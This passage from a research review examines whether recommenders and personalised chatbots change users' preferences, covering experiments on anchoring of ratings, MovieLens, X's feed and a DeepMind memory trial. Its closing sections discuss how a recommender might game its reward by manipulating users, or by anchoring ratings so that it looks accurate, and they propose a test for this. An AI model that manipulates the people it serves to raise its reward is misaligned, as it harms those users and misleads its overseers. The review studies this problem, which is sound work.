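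In the model, people's preferences are fixed and past use does not create a habit. Overuse, regret and abrupt quitting can all occur anyway, so seeing them on a real platform is not evidence that the system has shaped what people want. The model's weak point is its assumption that a person's considered side is always right, because people can also be too strict with themselves about what they enjoy.

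### Users who train their recommender

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player to test whether people deliberately steer their recommendations. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, each of whom listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The player chose every song at random, so differences in behaviour could not come from better or worse recommendations.

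The researchers told half the participants they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half the study was about the public's taste in music. Those expecting recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes on average and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. They seemed to give up some enjoyable listening in order to teach the system more.

Before the second session, the researchers also told some people that the system would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and others that it would pay more attention to listening time. The first group rated an average of 11.7 songs and the second 6.4. Some people may have done what they thought the experimenters wanted, but that can't easily explain why the second group rated fewer songs than people who received no such information, since its instructions did not mention ratings.

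Afterwards, the researchers asked whether people ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47% described doing so, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. One person had given a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed, in case the system played too many like them. The 47% figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers, and the share it counted as deliberate had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across ten attempts.

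Such behaviour biases an estimator that takes choices at face value. Suppose that Ruth's chance of liking a cycling video depends on how much she enjoys it, u, and on how she expects the like to affect her later recommendations, f:

P(like) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u + f)))

She enjoys the video, so u is 1, but she fears a flood of cycling videos, so f is −2. She would like the video 73% of the time if she ignored the future, but she likes it only 27% of the time. An estimator that leaves out f will therefore estimate u as −1. More data or a correction for exposure bias won't help, because the error comes from misinterpreting her reaction, not from which videos she saw.

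The error may do no harm at first, since Ruth wanted fewer cycling videos and will get fewer. But if the company changes its system and Ruth now believes that likes don't affect her feed, f becomes 0 and her rate of liking cycling videos rises from 27% to 73%. The company might conclude that the new system is better, or that Ruth has come to enjoy cycling, even though her taste hasn't changed.

Cen and colleagues told people how the system supposedly worked, whereas users of real platforms have to guess. The experiment also measured group averages, so it can't show how many individuals changed their behaviour.

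### Surveys and controls in live ranking

Platforms can reduce their dependence on behaviour by asking people what they want. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey, shown in randomly chosen viewing sessions, in which people rate how well a video matches their interests from 1 to 5. According to the surveys, only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rules had identified as matching someone's interests actually did.

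Meta trained a small model to estimate survey answers for videos it had not asked about, using the main ranking model's predictions as input. The model raised the share of correct matches to 63.2%. Facebook now moves videos up or down according to these estimates. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The better ratings are unsurprising, because Meta had trained the model on the same kind of survey. The rise in engagement is more informative, because it suggests that a platform can give weight to stated preferences without losing activity.

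Answers are scarce, however. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the video company Kuaishou asks a satisfaction question on about 0.5% of views and gets a response to under 2% of those questions, which is fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. Their system learns from the answers through a separate set of weights, so that clicks and watch time don't outweigh them, and it improved Kuaishou's satisfaction measures in live tests. The question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it misses many videos that people rejected at once.

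The researchers checked the survey by confirming that satisfied viewers also engaged more than usual. This suggests that viewers did not answer carelessly, but using behaviour to judge stated preferences is again close to circular.

A company's goals can also influence which question it asks users. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues tested a question for Meta that asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for similar posts. They favoured it because the answers predicted next-day visits better than either engagement or answers about whether a video was worth the person's time. Using it in ranking increased both engagement and return visits in a 14-day experiment. Answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.63, so they are related but not interchangeable. Ruth, for example, could truthfully say that she will come back for angry housing articles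 and that they are not worth her time.

Feed controls let people say what they want without waiting for a survey. Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023) introduced "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons, which temporarily raise or lower the ranking of a video and others like it. People may be able to convey more in a longer conversation. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people preferred a feed based on an interview about what they wanted 48% of the time, preferred the baseline feed 29% of the time, and had no preference the rest of the time.

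### How hard it is to leave a category on Amazon

All these studies compare signals with wishes over a short period. In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse*, Rystrøm (2023) used Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to examine whether it had become harder for customers to show the recommender that they had lost interest in a category, such as thrillers.

The measure, called Barrier-to-Exit, scores each person's interest in a category by adding up their ratings in a period, giving more weight to books that fit the category well. A person's preference counts as having changed when this score goes from more than two standard deviations above their recent average to more than two below it. The barrier is the sum of the scores in between, so someone who keeps rating thrillers for a long time during this change has a higher barrier than someone who stops quickly.

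After adjusting for how many books people rated, Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by about 1.8% a year, or roughly 43% over 20 years. The trend is statistically clear, but it is unclear how it relates to Amazon's recommender, because Amazon relies heavily on purchases and browsing, which the study had no data on, and customers often write ratings to advise other shoppers. The data also contain few observations from the early years.

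The measure is defined only for people who rated many books and then changed their preferences, so it covers about 50,000 very active customers out of some 15 million. It excludes anyone who never moved away from a category, the group a coercive recommender would affect most.

Rystrøm concludes that the study provides no "smoking gun" for manipulation. The barrier could have grown because the recommender kept people in their old categories, because Amazon offered more books in each category, or because the kind of customer who writes reviews had changed. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare similar customers who received different recommendations.

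## Randomised experiments on whether personalised systems change people

Researchers can test whether a system changes people by randomly assigning them to groups that use different versions of it, then comparing the groups afterwards. They still have to work out what kind of change they have measured. Suppose Ruth's assistant recommends an article on archaeology and shows her a prediction that she will rate it 4.5 out of 5. Reading the article might make her enjoy archaeology more, which is a change of taste. She might instead learn that the article suits tastes she already had, which is a change of belief. She might start following the site that published it, which is a change of habit and affects what she sees later. Or she might think the article deserves a 3 but give it 3.5 because she saw the prediction, which changes only her reported rating. Any of these could raise the assistant's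 estimate of her interest in archaeology, but only the first is a change in what she likes.

### Ratings that move towards the prediction

In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues asked people to rate films they had already rated. People gave much the same ratings as before when the screen showed no prediction. When it showed a "predicted" rating one point above or below their old one, their new ratings tended to move in that direction. People could detect when a system was manipulating its predictions.

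Those people were remembering films, so the number may have filled a gap in their memory. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) tested people who had just watched something for the first time. In the first of three experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy and rated it from 1 to 5. Most of them also saw a made-up rating that the researchers presented as a recommender's prediction.

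| Prediction shown | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 4.5, before watching | 3.48 |
| 4.5, after watching | 3.43 |
| None | 3.22 |
| 1.5, after watching | 2.88 |
| 1.5, before watching | 2.78 |

People who saw the high prediction before watching rated the episode 0.70 points (0.71 standard deviations) higher than people who saw the low one. The effect was not significantly smaller when people saw the prediction after the episode, when it could no longer change how much they had enjoyed it. This comparison suggests that the prediction mainly changed the ratings people reported, although the researchers describe their results as evidence that preferences are malleable.

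Two further groups read that the recommender was at an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative. The gap between those shown high and low predictions shrank to 0.25 points, which could easily be due to chance, so people were not simply copying the number either.

The second experiment used a real recommender and 197 new participants. The researchers raised its predicted rating by 1.5 points for some people and lowered it by 1.5 for others. Ratings, measured relative to the original predictions, were 0.52 points (0.53 standard deviations) higher in the first group than in the second. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes whose predicted ratings the researchers had shifted by various amounts. Ratings moved by an average of 0.35 points for each point of distortion. The journal version, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), concludes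 that the effect is linear over the range tested.

Predictions can also affect what people will pay. According to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School, each extra star in a song's recommendation raised the price participants would pay for it by 10–15%. The effect therefore extends beyond how people fill in a rating form. Their tastes needn't have changed, though, because someone who takes the stars as evidence that they will like a song has a reason to pay more for it.

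### How a rating contaminates the next prediction

Recommenders use ratings both to check their predictions and to make new ones. In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), Adomavicius and colleagues point out that both uses assume the rating is independent of the prediction the person saw. They call the failure of this assumption "preference pollution".

The figure from the joke experiment gives a rough idea of its size, if ordinary prediction errors have the same effect as deliberate distortions:

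reported rating = true rating + 0.35 × (prediction shown − true rating)

Suppose Ruth would rate an article 3 if she saw no prediction, but the assistant shows her a prediction of 4 and she rates it 3.35. The assistant records an error of 0.65 when the true error was 1, so it looks more accurate than it is. It also stores a rating that is 0.35 too high, and collaborative filtering may use that rating to recommend the article to similar readers.

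If the assistant used 3.35 as its prediction for the next reader with the same taste, that reader would rate the article about 3.12. The error would shrink from 1 to 0.35 and then to 0.12, so anchoring would slow the correction without preventing it. Real systems combine each new rating with many older ones, which slows the correction further. In a simulation in *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance* (Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius, 2022), large rating biases did disproportionately more harm over time than small ones. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* explores one possible repair, an algorithm that adjusts ratings after people submit them.

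A recommender evaluated on the accuracy of its predictions has an incentive to influence ratings, because showing people a prediction before they rate something moves their ratings towards it and makes it look more accurate. This can happen without any change in their tastes.

### A film experiment that measured beliefs

*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) studies what people expected from films they had not yet seen. It reports a six-month experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but does not show them, and analyses data from 1,006 users.

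For each user, the researchers took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them at random into three equally promising groups of 250. The site could recommend films only from the first group. A survey drew films from the first two groups, showed users each film's title and poster, and asked how they expected to rate it and how sure they were. Films from the third group were neither recommended nor included in the survey.

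Users watched about 1.2% of the films in the third group during the study. Appearing only in the survey raised that share by 0.2 percentage points, while being eligible for recommendation raised it by 1.8. Recommendations therefore did much more than remind people that a film existed.

The recommendations seem to have worked partly by giving people information. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expected rating towards the site's prediction. Users who were already confident changed little. Recommendations also raised the chance that someone would open a film's details page from 1.2% to about 5.7%. A later version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2024), reports that the information had a particularly strong effect on less experienced consumers.

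The two effects are hard to separate completely. Seeing a film's poster in a questionnaire is probably a weaker reminder than seeing it among the eight "top picks" on the home page, and users could not click through from the survey to read more. The site also displayed its predicted ratings, so some of the change in people's expectations may have been anchoring of the kind Adomavicius and colleagues found. Anchoring of survey answers would not explain why people watched more of the recommended films, although the researchers had to rely on users' own reports of what they had watched.

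The experiment suggested how a recommender could alter later choices without changing tastes. After watching a film, people became more certain about similar films, and they were more likely to watch films they felt certain about. If Ruth watches one recommended documentary about Roman roads, she may choose another because she knows what to expect, even if she likes the subject no more than before. In her viewing history, this would look much like a growing interest in archaeology. The experiment did not test whether users came to enjoy different kinds of film.

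### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Political attitudes are harder to explain as predictions about what someone will enjoy. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users of X in the summer of 2023 and randomly assigned them to one of the site's two feeds for about seven weeks. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts the person followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts the person did not follow. Participants were paid to stay on the assigned feed, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

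Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could run two experiments at once. Among the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed, they compared those who switched to the algorithmic feed with those who stayed. Among the 3,759 who had started on the algorithmic feed, they compared those who switched to the chronological feed with those who stayed. The table gives the effect of each switch in percentage points.

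| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
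| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of turning the algorithm on were statistically significant, but turning it off had no statistically significant effects. The group that could turn it off was three times as large, so a reversal of similar size would have been easier to detect.

Across all the questions about policies and current events combined, turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If attitudes follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with, how they felt about the two parties, or how satisfied they were with their lives.

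The average effect may hide large differences between people. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

### Why turning it off did not undo the effect

The researchers used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in some participants' chronological and algorithmic feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. The algorithmic feed also had more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many by news organisations.

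People who turned the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists. Those follows still affect what people see if they switch back to the chronological feed, which consists of posts from followed accounts. At the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had turned the algorithm on than in those of people who had never used it during the study. People who turned the algorithm off did not significantly change whom they followed, so they continued to see posts from accounts they might have found through it.

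This explanation fits the data, but the experiment did not test all of it, because no participant had the algorithm turned on and then off during the study. The evidence on follows is also thin. The researchers had follow lists for 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed, and the 3.7-point difference amounts to about ten people.

The researchers also did not randomise which feed people started on. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, were more likely to have a degree and used X more. The difference between the effects of the two switches remained after adjusting for such characteristics. However, people who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to political posts, perhaps because they care more about controlling what they see.

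The result casts doubt on a common method of measuring a recommender's influence by turning it off and looking for a change. It also makes the natural preference shift harder to estimate. If an algorithm has already influenced whom Ruth follows, her chronological feed does not show what she would have seen without the algorithm.

In most cases, people did not move far enough to change their political identity. The final survey took place while they were still using their assigned feeds, so the study can't show how long the new attitudes would last. Some of the answers may reflect new beliefs about current events, while the answers about policy priorities are closer to a change in what people want. People also changed their habits by following new accounts, which could keep affecting both their beliefs and what they want.

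### The null results on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

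That experiment resembles the half of the X study in which people turned the algorithm off, and the two results agree. Switching to a chronological feed did not change users' attitudes during the experiment. The algorithm could still have influenced them earlier, because participants had already used it and could have kept the opinions they formed and the accounts they followed as a result.

The platforms may also differ. Politics is an unusually large part of what people read on X, and the effect of an algorithm depends on which posts it promotes. In two other experiments, researchers paid Facebook users to leave the site. Leaving reduced political polarisation in the 2018 experiment and reported support for Trump in the 2020 one, though the second effect fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving removes posts from followed accounts as well as those an algorithm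 adds, so these results are consistent with the explanation based on follows.

Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment on X in which a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed, and this changed how participants felt about their political opponents. X's own algorithm had no such effect, perhaps because it did not change the amount of hostile material as sharply, or because seven weeks of ordinary use was a weaker treatment.

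### Five days with a personalised assistant

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of personalised language models at Google DeepMind. For five consecutive days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for relationship advice. The chatbot suggested a topic each day, such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained friendship.

The researchers assigned participants to three groups. The first used a model that had no information about them. The second used a model that received a summary of their earlier conversations, much like the memory features of commercial assistants. The third used a model that received a description of them based on a long questionnaire about their life, personality and interests. Compared with the model without information, participants rated the memory model 0.67 standard deviations more personalised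 and the questionnaire model 0.79 standard deviations more personalised.

Most of the changes occurred in all three groups. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations per session. They are larger than conventional effect sizes would be because the researchers' model first removes lasting differences between people.

| Outcome | Average change per session |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.19 |
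| Perceived competence of the chatbot | +0.15 |
| Perceived usefulness of the chatbot | +0.12 |
| Reported depth and intimacy of the conversation | +0.12 |
| Willingness to take the chatbot's advice | +0.08 |

By the end, participants also found it more acceptable for people to seek care and friendship from chatbots and tell them intimate things. Personalisation made no significant difference to how close people felt to the model, how creepy they found it, or whether they regretted sharing information.

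Akbulut and colleagues attribute the changes common to all the groups to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one. Answering the same questions every day, or thinking about relationships for a week, could have produced some of these changes. Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about differences between the three kinds of model.

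A few of those comparisons did show differences:

- **Taking advice.** After the first session, people with personalised models were less willing to take the advice they received, by 0.35 standard deviations with the memory model and 0.41 with the questionnaire model. The questionnaire group then partly caught up.
- **Sharing information.** The number of personal details people revealed grew faster with the memory model. Over the five days it averaged 3.34 per session, compared with 3.04 for the ordinary model, a difference just short of statistical significance. People using the memory model did not report more intimate conversations.
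- **Asking other people.** Comfort with asking people for advice fell in the ordinary and memory groups. The questionnaire group ended the study 0.29 standard deviations more comfortable asking experts than the ordinary group.
- **Accepting suggestions.** In a separate task about unusual uses for a household object, people who had used the memory model accepted slightly more of an AI's plausible suggestions (0.17 standard deviations). They did not accept more of its impossible ones.

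The researchers suggest that people may at first resist advice from a model that seems to know too much about them. This can't fully explain the first result, because the memory model had no memories in the first session. But it had the same instructions to personalise its answers as the questionnaire model, so the wording of those instructions may have put people off.

Only the result about asking experts remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. They did not apply the correction to the other three results, which they had not planned in advance, so some of these may be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.30 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. Five days is also a short time for an effect that might build up over months.

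The result about sharing information matters most for preference models. If an assistant that remembers what people say encourages them to say more, it will learn about them faster, and they may not notice how much they have revealed. Ruth might mention her exam, her mortgage and a quarrel with her sister in a week of conversations that felt no more personal than usual. Her profile would be fuller, but nothing in this trial suggests that her tastes would change. The researchers measured people's opinions of chatbots, how much they disclosed and whom they would ask for advice, so the changes they found are mostly in attitudes and possible habits.

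### Why an effect does not reveal an incentive

In the experiments on ratings, researchers chose the false predictions themselves, and these predictions changed people's ratings even though the software had no incentive to change them. MovieLens makes no money from what its users watch, yet its recommendations changed their choices. The models in the Google DeepMind trial received new notes about some participants but were not trained on their reactions, so they could not have learned during the study that a particular way of influencing those people worked.

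X is a harder case because turning on the algorithm made people use the site more, which benefits the company. At least three explanations fit the political results. The algorithm may have promoted posts that people were likely to react to that day, changing their attitudes as a side effect. The company may have set its ranking rules to favour certain material. Or training may have favoured recommendations that changed people in ways that made them more active later. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it measured only the algorithm's overall effect.

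Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering suggests a more direct test. A platform could train two recommenders on the same data, one with its usual reward and one whose reward gives no credit for clicks that result from changes in the user, and randomly assign people to them. If the first recommender showed systematically different posts and changed people more, that would be evidence that it was exploiting the incentive to change them. The platform would still have to estimate what users would have clicked if they had not changed, which is hard once they have used an algorithmic feed.
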